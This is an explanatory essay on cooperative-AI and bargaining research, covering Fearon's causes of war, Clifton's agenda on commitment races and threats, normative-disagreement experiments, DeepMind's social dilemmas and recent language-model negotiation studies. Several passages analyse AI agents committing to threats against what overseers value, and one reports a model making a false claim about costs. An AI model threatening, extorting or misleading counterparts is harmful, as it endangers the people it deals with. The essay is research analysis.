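He found three reasons they might still fail to reach a deal. The first is that they may have *private information*. If both are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, so neither can trust what the other says. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side even odds. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply told them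 this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

The countries may also be unable to make a *credible commitment*. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Repeated encounters don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead and can't retaliate.

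Finally, the dispute may be over *indivisible stakes*, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon accepted the logic of this explanation but found it less compelling than the others. The side that gives way can usually receive money or a concession on another issue. If it can't, the parties can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts.

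### A war fought in a simulator

Clifton's agenda describes a more elaborate way to draw lots. Two countries, A and B, want the same territory, and both trust a simulator that shows how often each would win a war over it. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to either country, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and a real war would reduce each side's payoff by 3.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
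| **Real war** | 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 | 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 |
| **One draw from the simulator** | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

A country that surrenders gets nothing, so without the simulator both countries fight and lose a combined 6. If they let a single run of the simulator decide who gets the territory, each has the same chance of winning it as it would in a war, and they avoid the losses from fighting.

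Clifton credits the argument to Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Powell compared such an agreement to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of going to court but works only if the loser can't go to court anyway. In the example, a country that loses the draw gets nothing if it keeps its word, but by attacking, A could still expect 3 and B could expect 1. Powell concluded that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because there is a deal both sides prefer to war and the difficulty is making them stick to it.

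The countries also have to agree on A's chances before they can set up a fair draw, and private information may keep them from agreeing. Clifton therefore regarded private information and the inability to commit as the most plausible of Fearon's explanations, and built the agenda around them.

One reader of the forum version objected that the same reasoning could rule out commitment problems instead. If the countries can divide the stakes and will disclose what they know, they can agree on a fixed split that both prefer to war, and then neither has a reason to break the agreement. Clifton admitted that the text had left out the main point, which is that the balance of power can shift. A country growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour today's terms once it could get better ones by force. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good, even if the stakes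 are divisible and neither side has secrets.

This answers the objection, and Powell worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose that war permanently destroys a fraction d of what the two countries are dividing, and that the rising country's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ. If both care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining country prefers to attack at once whenever

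Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a tenth of the value, a rise of just over 11 percentage points is enough. AI could cause a shift of that size. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations to states competing to build superintelligent AI, and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds.

Private information is also hard to overcome through bargaining. Clifton cites a result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay about countries that know their own strength but not each other's. A settlement certain to prevent war must satisfy each country even if that country is as strong as it could possibly be, so such a settlement exists only if war is costly enough. Suppose the territory is again worth 10, and each country at its strongest would expect to win with probability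 0.8. Each must then receive at least 8 minus its cost of war. If war costs each country 3, each needs at least 5, which is just possible. If war costs each country 2, they need at least 6 each, or 12 in total, which is more than the territory is worth.

The result also assumes that the countries agree on how military strength translates into chances of winning. They could ask a trusted third party to estimate this, but they would then have to agree on the third party. Clifton saw a danger that each attempt to settle a disagreement would give them something else to bargain over.

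### Commitment races

In Fearon's model and in Fey and Ramsay's, peace is easier to reach when both sides would lose more by fighting, which counts against the premise that more powerful agents will lose more. The same thing happens in Chicken. With Clifton's payoffs, drivers who choose at random crash once in a hundred rounds. If each lost 20 in a crash instead of 10, they would hold out less often and crash once in 400 rounds, so their average loss from crashes would fall by half. More destructive power makes the players worse off on average only if something stops them from being this careful.

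A *commitment race*, an idea Clifton takes from the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, could do that. Each driver in Chicken gains by being the first to commit, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other. If both do this at once, they crash and each loses 10. AI agents, or the people in charge of them, might likewise rush to commit to carrying out a threat if others refuse their demands. They would have to commit before knowing much about the other side, because waiting to find out could mean losing the race.

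Clifton left open whether, and under what conditions, agents would be safer if they could inspect one another. Inspection could reveal a commitment before it is complete, as when a country notices that its rival is building a doomsday device. But it could also give agents more reason to commit, since a driver in a game of chicken gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it.

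Better commitments could also help agents cooperate. The agenda describes a construction by Moshe Tennenholtz in which two players of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a computer program that can read the other's code. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Once both players have submitted this program, neither can gain by switching to a different one, because the other player's program would then defect. However, both players must choose exactly the same program, and each must be able to check that the code it reads controls what the other does. Clifton gives the example of two robots that have to press buttons. One robot's program might output "cooperate" while its hand presses the button for defection.

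Clifton also suggested a safer commitment for agents that can make threats. Instead of committing to carry out a threat unless it receives an entire prize, an agent commits to do so only if the other side rejects a particular split. The split must give each agent more than it would expect from playing Chicken at random. In Clifton's version of the game, that expected payoff is −0.1 each, so almost any split would work. The agents still have to settle on the same split, and Clifton called the mechanism "brittle" because it fails if they use different rules for dividing the prize or have slightly different estimates of what each stands to gain. CLR's researchers later tested this kind of failure in experiments on normative disagreement.

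Clifton warned that the research itself could do harm, because a better technical understanding of commitment might make threats more effective and more common. Some critics argue that game theory had been misused before, when Cold War strategists did damage by applying idealised models of rationality too naively.

### Threats against what an agent values

According to the standard theory, a threat between two rational strangers who will never meet again shouldn't work. Suppose a threatener demands something worth 5. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Once the target has refused, the threatener has nothing to gain by following through, so a target that foresees this will ignore the threat.

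Clifton didn't expect this reasoning to protect powerful AI systems. An agent that expects to make more threats may carry one out to build a reputation, and an agent that has committed in advance to carrying out a threat can't back down. Some agents might simply be inclined to carry out threats, as people are in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically reject unfair offers even though it costs them money. AI systems might acquire a similar tendency if people remain involved in their decisions or if they learn by interacting with other agents.

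The target of a threat also matters. If people come to rely on AI delegates to gather resources and keep them safe, a threatener could target that work, for example by destroying a delegate's resources or its ability to keep its overseer alive and comfortable. It could also target what the overseer values most deeply. Clifton thought these threats might be much worse, and wanted research into how to steer threateners towards targets where less is at stake. One proposal in the agenda, surrogate goals, would give an agent an extra goal that others can threaten harmlessly.

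These threats connect bargaining theory with the suffering that concerned CLR in the preface. Intent alignment offers little protection against them and might even make them more attractive. If a delegate faithfully represents a person who cares about suffering, others can pressure it by threatening to cause suffering.

### What Clifton took from the DeepMind papers

Clifton saw this programme as compatible with the study of social dilemmas. The agenda describes many of the failures it deals with as mutual defection in a social dilemma, using the same formal definition as Leibo and colleagues. An arms race between two states is an example, since both would be better off disarming but neither wants to disarm alone. Clifton cites the 2017 orchard paper by Perolat and colleagues for dilemmas over a common resource. The agenda also recommends the games of Leibo and colleagues as environments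 for studying cooperation using existing machine learning tools.

Clifton found no general method, with a sound theoretical basis, for getting learning agents to cooperate, and sketched one for two agents in the agenda. The agents or their overseers first agree on a welfare function, which scores every pair of policies, and find the pair that scores highest. Each agent then follows its part of that pair while checking for signs of defection, and switches to a punishment policy if it detects any.

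Agreeing to maximise "welfare" doesn't settle much until the parties choose a function. Suppose the agents can pick from three pairs of policies, and measure each agent's gain against what it would get if they failed to agree. Three of the functions in Clifton's list each recommend a different pair:

| Welfare function | Gains of 10 and 2 | Gains of 7 and 4 | Gains of 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** (the sum) | **12** | 11 | 10 |
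| **Nash** (the product) | 20 | **28** | 25 |
| **Egalitarian** (the smaller gain) | 2 | 4 | **5** |

All three have reasonable arguments in their favor. Clifton notes that earlier work on cooperation in sequential social dilemmas had implicitly used the sum, which can look like the obvious choice in a symmetric game. People in bargaining experiments often reach outcomes that differ from those theorists recommend.

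How well the detector works depends on what the agents can see. If an agent can observe its partner's actions, it can compare them directly with the agreed policy. If it can see only its own rewards, it can check whether they have fallen below what cooperation should produce. It could also train a model to estimate the probability that its partner is still cooperating. The last two methods can raise false alarms.

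The harshest punishment policy, *grim trigger*, reduces the partner's payoff as far as possible from the first defection onwards. If both agents can see everything the other does, grim trigger keeps them cooperating in equilibrium, because neither can gain by defecting. Clifton nevertheless called it "an extremely dangerous strategy" and noted that it does poorly in tests on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After a false alarm, two agents that both wanted to cooperate could punish each other indefinitely. The Center on Long-Term Risk's March 2021 list of causes of conflict included punishment for a defection that never happened. Its example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system wrongly reported an American missile launch. Clifton suggested training more forgiving punishment policies, similar to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

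The two groups therefore shared their starting definitions and some of their test games, but differed in emphasis. Leibo and colleagues varied the environment and observed what their agents learned to do. Clifton focused more on what developers could arrange before their agents met and what would happen if those arrangements failed. Clifton was also warier of training many agents together, which DeepMind's researchers saw as a way to develop cooperative skill. In the agenda, Clifton raises the possibility that such training will produce agents that punish perceived unfairness at their own expense, as people do, and asks whether those agents could still bargain peacefully.

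The agenda also goes much further into philosophy. Its last part includes a puzzle, adapted from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 strangers receive the same letter. Each can either take $5 or give the other 19 $2 each. Whatever the others do, each person is $5 richer for taking the money. But if the 20 reason so similarly that they all choose alike, each gets $38 if they all give and only $5 if they all take. Clifton wanted to know whether AI systems would treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents would choose, and thought that getting this right might matter even more than giving them the right goals. He acknowledged that such theory may be of little use if future AI systems are black boxes made by machine learning.

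### Agents with incompatible beliefs

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, published a few months after the agenda, Clifton looked more closely at developers who each release an agent to act on their behalf. Each agent in the model is fully aligned with its developer. Ideally, the agents' behaviour would maximise a welfare function that all the developers accept, and no developer could gain by releasing a different agent. Clifton identified two problems that could prevent this.

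One is *equilibrium selection*. An indefinitely repeated game usually has many equilibria, because the players can sustain almost any pattern of play by punishing departures from it. In Clifton's example, a lopsided version of Chicken, players who take turns at winning average 1.75 and 0.5 per round. To equalize their payoffs, they would have to play twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other. The player who gets less from taking turns might also demand a bigger share on the grounds that it can hurt its rival more than its rival can hurt it. Two companies could each train a population of agents to behave fairly among themselves, and the populations could still clash when they met.

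The other is *prior selection*. A prior is what an agent believes before it has specific evidence, in this case about another agent's secrets. Clifton's example is a threatener that may have committed itself to carrying out its threat. With the payoffs used above, the target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it should give in only if it thinks the commitment is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. Suppose the commitment is real, and the threatener believes the target puts the probability at 70 per cent. The threatener expects the target to give in, so it goes ahead with the threat. If the target actually puts the probability at 30 per cent, it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat. The target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2.

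If both had worked from the same figure, the threat would not have been carried out. At 30 per cent, the threatener would have known that the target would refuse and wouldn't have made the threat. At 70 per cent, the target would have paid, so a shared prior prevents the destruction but not the extortion.

This goes beyond Fearon's 1995 account of war, which relied on the economist John Harsanyi's assumption that two rational agents with the same information will reach the same beliefs, so that they disagree only because of private information. Fearon recognised that analysts in different countries might read the same complicated evidence differently, but treated this as a limit on their rationality. Clifton saw no reason to expect agents from different developers to start with the same prior beliefs. An agent's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of a neural network, many different priors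 may be reasonable, and an agent can learn little from observation about what others are hiding. By March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk was saying that much of its recent thinking concerned incompatible commitments and uncertainty about how determined the other side is. It suspected that even highly intelligent agents could misjudge each other badly enough for cooperation to fail catastrophically.

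Clifton thought developers could avoid both problems by building a single agent together or by choosing a matching set of agents. If that was too ambitious, they could agree on procedures for only the most dangerous encounters. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs wouldn't work, because the target in the example would want to understate how seriously it took the threat. The developers could instead agree beforehand on a standard for judging how well a belief fits the evidence available to both sides, and have their agents adopt the one that fits best.

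Shah doubted that this needed the language of priors and equilibria. He preferred to describe the difficulty as not knowing who your partner is, and worried that the formal version would encourage solutions that work only for perfectly rational agents. Clifton replied that developers, unlike strangers, can coordinate on how they design their agents and so make sure the agents know who their partners are. Shah answered that developers who could coordinate that closely might as well deploy one agent. Another commenter thought developers might know a good deal about each other's agents but be unable to settle in advance every situation the agents could face.

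## Which games to study: one cooperative outcome or several

Clifton's 2019 agenda treated social dilemmas and bargaining as parts of one subject. In a March 2021 overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk distinguished them more sharply. It objected that the sequential social dilemmas studied so far each had one compelling cooperative outcome, whereas real negotiations usually have several and the parties want different ones. If the objection is right, an agent could learn to cooperate perfectly in those games and still be unable to agree on a price.

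In a social dilemma as Leibo and colleagues define it, mutual cooperation has the largest total payoff, the largest minimum payoff and the largest product of payoffs. Both players have the same four possible payoffs, and the definition requires that 2R > T + S, which gives mutual cooperation the largest total. It is also best for whoever is worst off, since R is greater than both S and P. Its product is largest because two positive numbers that add up to less than 2R multiply to less than R². In DeepMind's version of Chicken, mutual cooperation beats the unequal outcomes by 6 to 5 on the sum, 3 to 1 on the smaller payoff and 9 to 4 on the product. Two developers could therefore pick different welfare functions from Clifton's table and still train their agents to aim for the same outcome.

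### A concert with no obvious compromise

Stastny and colleagues made the two friends' payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky asymmetric to allow for disagreement.

| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The row player still prefers Bach and the column player still prefers Stravinsky. But there is now a respectable argument for each concert, and another for tossing a coin that both can see:

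| | Row player | Column player | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both go to Bach** | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| **Both go to Stravinsky** | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| **Fair coin** | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

A biased coin would give a lower product. If the coin picks Bach with probability p, the players expect 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The product is 4 + 2p − 2p², which is highest when p is one half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each player the same fraction of its maximum possible payoff, also recommends the fair coin, because the row player expects 3 out of a possible 4 and the column player 1.5 out of a possible 2.

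Suppose the row player's developer trains its agent to maximise the sum of payoffs, and the column player's developer trains its agent to protect whoever is worst off. The row player goes to Bach, the column player goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. If the developers swap rules, the row player goes to Stravinsky and the column player to Bach, each choosing the concert the other prefers, and both still get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, meaning that the agents follow different but defensible rules for choosing among cooperative outcomes.

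An impartial rule, meaning one that ignores which player is which, can rule out the greediest demands. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose two equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). The column player does slightly better in the second. But an impartial rule has to rate (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and both players would prefer (15, 10) to (11, 1), so the rule cannot support a demand for (1, 11). It also cannot choose between Bach and Stravinsky in the asymmetric game.

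The disagreement also depends on comparing one player's points with the other's. If the column player's payoffs are doubled, the payoffs for the two concerts become (4, 2) and (2, 4), the game becomes symmetric, and a fair coin is the natural compromise again. Maximizing the Nash product selects the same coin either way, because doubling one player's payoffs doubles every product. Such rescaling can change the result under the sum or the worst-off rule, so a company that measures its agent's success in money and another that measures it in hours saved would have to agree on an exchange rate before using either rule.

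### Four environments and two learning algorithms

Stastny and colleagues wanted to separate the temptation to cheat from disagreement over terms. They used two existing environments and built two new ones.

| Environment | Temptation to defect | Room for normative disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
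| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid picking up coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Their combined score is highest if each takes only coins of its own colour.

The bargaining version has one coin that the players can collect only by stepping on it together, and another that only the player of the matching colour can take. Always collecting the shared coin gives the largest combined payoff, but one player gains more from it than the other. A rule that takes inequality into account lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take the solo coin without retaliation.

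The researchers trained agents with two algorithms known for producing cooperation. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to do better against its partner as the partner now plays. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, also takes into account that the partner is about to learn something too. If each policy had a single adjustable number, θ, player 1 would change its own by

δ [ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ].

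Here V₁ and V₂ are the players' long-run payoffs, and δ and η set the size of the steps. The first term is the ordinary step. The second measures how player 1's change would alter the direction of the partner's next step, and how much player 1 would gain or lose as a result. This lets an agent learn to cooperate because cooperating makes its partner more cooperative.

The second algorithm, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, works much like the method Clifton had sketched in the agenda, with temporary punishments. The original version, by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, maximises the players' combined payoff. Stastny and colleagues let it maximise any welfare function. They used the combined payoff and an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty from the combined payoff for any gap between the players' recent rewards.

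LOLA has no welfare function to set. For that algorithm, the researchers sorted trained agents by the kind of outcome they had reached.

### What happened when the agents met strangers

The researchers tested each agent in *self-play*, with a partner from the same training run, and in *cross-play*, with a partner from a separate run. Cross-play stands in for a meeting between agents from different companies. To avoid favouring one idea of fairness, they scored each pair of policies, π, by whichever welfare function, w, was kindest to it:

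NormalizedScore(π) = max over w of [ w(π) − w(π_d) ] / [ w* − w(π_d) ]

In this formula, π_d is a complete failure to cooperate and w* is the highest welfare the players could have achieved by that rule. A pair that always meets at Bach or always meets at Stravinsky scores 1. A pair that meets at Bach in half the rounds and fails to meet in the other half scores 0.5. The measure shows how much welfare the players lost, but not which player got the better deal.

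When agents from separate training runs were paired in cross-play, they typically cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when the functions differed. The simplest example is LOLA, whose agents all cooperated in cross-play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Bach or Stravinsky, different LOLA runs settled on different concerts, so agents that had done well with their own training partners failed with each other.

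Some mismatches did little harm. In the bargaining Coin Game, one pairing of a sum-maximising agent with an inequity-averse agent scored 0.12, but with the roles reversed the score was 0.92. This is probably because the two rules clash only when the disadvantaged player is inequity-averse. That player takes the solo coin as its fair share, and its partner treats this as cheating and punishes it. When the advantaged player is inequity-averse, it offers a concession that its partner never takes up. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing moves that were optimal by another impartial rule, so a disagreement about fairness can cause the false alarm that Clifton had warned about.

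The researchers created the disagreement on purpose, discarding any run in which an agent trained to maximise the sum in Bach or Stravinsky settled on the equal outcome instead. In the bargaining Coin Game, LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents, so the agents the researchers labelled "utilitarian" differed little from the rest, and mixing the two types caused little extra failure. The experiment therefore shows how much harm incompatible rules can do, but not how often developers would end up with them.

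### Agents that can change their rules

Stastny and colleagues' remedy was to make agents *norm-adaptive*, able to play by different norms depending on what has happened so far. They define a norm as including the behaviour it calls for, a way to tell when someone has departed from it, and a punishment. Their modified tit-for-tat agent has a list of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one. If its partner seems to be following a different one, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only if disagreement over welfare functions cannot explain what the partner did.

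In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that accept the same two rules and pick between them at random have an even chance of matching each time, so they usually lose only a few rounds. Coordination broke down only when the agents accepted no rule in common. In the bargaining Coin Game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 if the inequity-averse agent became flexible, and to 0.91 if the sum-maximising agent did.

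But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts either rule will end up following the inequity-averse rule whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Suppose each developer can build a flexible agent, or a rigid one that insists on the concert it prefers. Leaving out the rounds lost while the agents search for a match, their average payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky are:

| | Flexible | Rigid |
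|---|---|---|
| **Flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Rigid** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Norm-adaptive agents give developers a way out of the original problem, but the developers still have to bargain over who will be flexible, and that bargaining is another game of Chicken.

Stastny and colleagues argue that no better design can remove the trade-off entirely. Suppose that going to Stravinsky is an equilibrium of the repeated game, and that the row player's agent is built to insist on Bach. Against a partner built for the Stravinsky equilibrium, it cannot average more than the 2 it would get at Stravinsky, because otherwise insisting on Bach would be a profitable deviation and Stravinsky would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the column player's agent cannot average more than the 1 it would get at Bach. Each therefore gets at most what it would have had by accepting the other's preferred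 outcome, which is a third less than from the coin toss. To do better against partners that insist on a different outcome, and still reach a good outcome with everyone else, an agent has to give up its equilibrium policy, which leaves it open to exploitation. The result can also be much worse than these limits, and the paper constructs policies that are each optimal by their own rule but end up punishing each other for the rest of the game.

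The experiments have only two players, who know each other's rewards. Real negotiators often have reasons to hide what they want, and an agent that misjudges its partner's rewards could easily mistake greed for an unfamiliar idea of fairness. The researchers also wrote the welfare functions and the procedure for switching between them by hand. They suggested that future agents might instead learn to deliberate about which principles to use. They did not address disagreements about beliefs, which Clifton had treated as a separate cause of bargaining failure.

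### DeepMind's games with several good outcomes

DeepMind's researchers had a reasonable answer to the charge that their games were too easy. Their 2017 definition of a sequential social dilemma already covered Chicken, which is also a bargaining problem, and Wolfpack turned into Chicken under some settings. A sequential social dilemma can also give the players unequal payoffs. Stastny and colleagues describe their bargaining Coin Game as both a sequential social dilemma and a bargaining problem.

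DeepMind had also studied conventions among agents with different tastes a year before the normative disagreement paper. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) put 24 agents in a field with berries of five colours. Each agent earned two points for a berry of its favourite colour and one for any other. Berries of each colour ripened faster when there were more of that colour, so everyone would do best if the whole field were one colour. With two colours and two groups, the game is strategically equivalent to Bach or Stravinsky.

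The agents handled disagreement better than CLR's argument might suggest. When the field started out entirely yellow, four groups with different favourites learned to leave it yellow and ate as many berries as possible. In a longer run with a mixed field, 11 agents preferred red and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups. The field gradually turned red as one smaller group and then another began planting red. When four groups were the same size, the brightest colour won. Its brightness had nothing to do with fairness but gave the agents something to coordinate on.

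Köster and colleagues could also separate the two causes of failure, disagreement and free riding. Groups with competing tastes struggled to establish any colour. But even when all 24 agents liked the same colour, they stopped planting once it covered about 58 per cent of the field, well short of the best outcome, because each preferred to eat while others planted.

But all of these agents learned together over a long period, while the companies in CLR's scenario release theirs separately. One of Köster and colleagues' tests suggests this difference matters. They trained 12 neural networks and drew the 24 players from them at random for each episode, so most players preferred red in some episodes and another colour in others. The agents did not learn to switch conventions to suit the group.

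DeepMind's Melting Pot tests came out a few months after CLR's objection. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) lists Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky among its games. In its version of Chicken, the unequal outcomes give the players 5 and 2, a total of 7, while mutual cooperation gives them 3 each. Maximising the total therefore favours an unequal outcome, while maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours mutual cooperation. But the game is symmetric, and a fair coin toss between the two unequal outcomes would give each player 3.5 on average, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Melting Pot's Bach or Stravinsky, with payoffs of 3 and 2, also allows a fair coin toss. Its designers call it asymmetric because each player keeps a fixed role, but it lacks the kind of asymmetry that makes welfare functions disagree.

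The Melting Pot results hint at CLR's problem. In Bach or Stravinsky, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well as selfish agents during training, but scored closer to random play with unfamiliar partners. The designers suggested that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. That explanation is harder to apply to Bach or Stravinsky than to most games, because a player gains nothing when the choices don't match. A partner that causes trouble there is more likely to hold out for its preferred outcome than to exploit cooperation.

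On balance, CLR was right about the games that dominated the field, and its asymmetric games added something DeepMind's lacked. But its claim that the field had studied only dilemmas with one cooperative outcome was already too broad in March 2021, because Köster and colleagues had published a counterexample five months earlier.

### Language models that bargain

Researchers can now pair language models from different companies instead of imitating separate developers with separate training runs. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash play 720 games in every combination. Two agents drew on a shared stock of resources for private projects. In each round, each agent could send up to five messages before both bought at the same time. If they tried to buy more than was available, both got nothing.

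When interests conflicted most, mixed pairs did at least as well as pairs of the same model, although a simple reading of the 2021 paper would predict that they do worse. Claude and GPT-5 mini earned 80 per cent of the best joint reward, compared with 64 per cent for two copies of Claude and 68 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The mixed pair overdrew the stock in 11 per cent of rounds, compared with 30 per cent for the Claude pair and 23 per cent for the GPT-5 mini pair. It did not find the best allocation more often than the GPT-5 mini pair, so its advantage came from avoiding collisions. Where the players' interests were fully compatible, a weaker model tended to make a stronger one do worse.

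Yao and colleagues traced many of the failures to agents that stuck to early proposals or lost track of what they had promised. Agents also tended to split resources equally when an unequal split would have earned more in total. This tendency is nearly the opposite of normative disagreement, because the models seem to share an idea of what is fair.

In the games with the most conflict, pairs of copies that could exchange messages averaged 63 per cent of the best joint reward, compared with 18 per cent for pairs that could not. The agents in the 2021 experiments could not exchange messages, so those experiments may overstate how badly future systems would do. But communication does not help in every game. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), it consistently helped language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas GPT-4o coordinated less well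 with messages than without them in Bach or Stravinsky. The study ran fewer trials of the second game, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, CLR would have expected this difference if success in a social dilemma does little to predict success in bargaining.

Even two copies of the same model can disagree. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies coordinate well when their interests coincide, because they tend to think of the same answer. In Bach or Stravinsky, this similarity hurts some models. If both copies decide to insist on their own favourite, they choose different concerts.

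The broadest comparison so far suggests that models from different developers differ mainly in how they respond to the temptation to defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including Bach or Stravinsky, Chicken and the Nash demand game, in which players who together ask for more than the total get nothing. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination scores varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85. When models from different developers bargained, they demanded on average between 32 and 51 per cent of the total, whether or not they cooperated in other games. Almost any two of these average demands add up to no more than the total.

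This evidence is limited because the standard versions of these games have an obvious even split, which gives models little reason to disagree about what is fair. Affonso also had only 16 models play each other, most of them small and cheap. The nine frontier models played against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per match.

Two experiments come closer to testing rival ideas of fairness. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents instructed to be either aggressive or fair bargain over road space on behalf of self-driving and human-driven cars. The fair agents were generally more accommodating, though some negotiations ended in deadlock. Agents with expert knowledge of traffic sometimes took fairness to mean allowing for different safety needs rather than simply giving way, so the same instruction to be fair could be interpreted in more than one way. *Beyond Arrow's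 Impossibility* (2026) gives one agent an ethical framework for dividing scarce hospital resources among patients, then has it negotiate with an agent that has no framework or a deliberately biased one. This tests whether a principled agent can maintain its position, which is easier to judge than a dispute between two principled agents.

Other work suggests that language models often reach inefficient or uneven deals, a less visible failure than a breakdown in bargaining. The agents in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reached agreement easily, but few of their deals were both efficient and evenly balanced. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 games and 30 models, finds that more capable models raise the joint gains but also take more from weaker partners. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models tended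 to make concessions to get their offers accepted, while statistical agents built for the task captured the most value. These results fit the trade-off between flexibility and exploitation, in which an accommodating agent rarely ends up with (0, 0) but may repeatedly get the smaller share.

### Temptation or disagreement

The dispute over which games to study is a factual one about why independently developed systems fail to cooperate. A social dilemma is the better model if they fail mostly because one of them is tempted to defect, while an asymmetric bargaining problem is better if they fail mostly because they have incompatible ideas of a fair deal.

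Researchers could test whether cooperation fails because agents are tempted to cheat or because they disagree about which deal to make. They could pair agents from different companies in a game with unequal payoffs and an opportunity to cheat, then change one condition at a time. In some matches, the rules would enforce any deal the agents made. In others, the agents could still break their deals, but their developers would have given them the same welfare function. If enforcement removed most failures, temptation would be the main cause. If agents still failed to reach a deal when deals were enforceable, but reached one when they shared a welfare function, the cause would be disagreement. Köster and colleagues' berry field already allows a somewhat similar test, since they could remove the differences in taste and see how much free riding remained.

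Perhaps neither change would be enough. A model that forgets what it promised three messages ago will fail under any rule of fairness. Private information can also prevent a deal, as in Fearon's account of war. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that involves a false claim about costs and ends without a sale. The researchers would need to rerun it with both sides' costs disclosed to tell whether private information or a dispute over fairness prevented the sale.

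## What counts as success: average reward, peace or the worst outcome

Researchers who study agents in a game have to decide what to measure. In 2017, DeepMind's researchers wanted to know how a society of learning agents behaves, so they measured several aspects of it. By 2021 they wanted to know which training methods produce agents that can cope with strangers, and a single score made the methods easier to compare. CLR wanted to prevent disasters that might happen only once, which an average over many games can hide.

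### Four measures for one orchard

Researchers can track the progress of an agent that learns alone by its reward. Perolat and colleagues argued that no single measure is enough to track a group with mixed motives, and they used four.

In their orchard, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many others remain within two squares. The chance is 10 per cent per step with more than four apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, and 1 per cent with one or two. With none, nothing grows back until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent benefits from picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone leaves some apples behind. As in Gathering, agents can also fire a beam to remove one another, here for 25 steps, though aiming it takes some time away from picking.

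Suppose an episode lasts T steps and has N agents, and agent i collects a total reward of Rᵢ. The four measures, which the researchers averaged over episodes, are:

- **Efficiency**, the group's reward per step: (R₁ + … + R_N) / T.
- **Equality**: 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N ΣᵢRᵢ). The fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income.
- **Sustainability**, the average step at which agents collect their apples. Steady picking over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and stripping the orchard early gives less.
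- **Peace**: (NT − steps that agents spend removed) / T, which is the average number of agents in the game at any moment.

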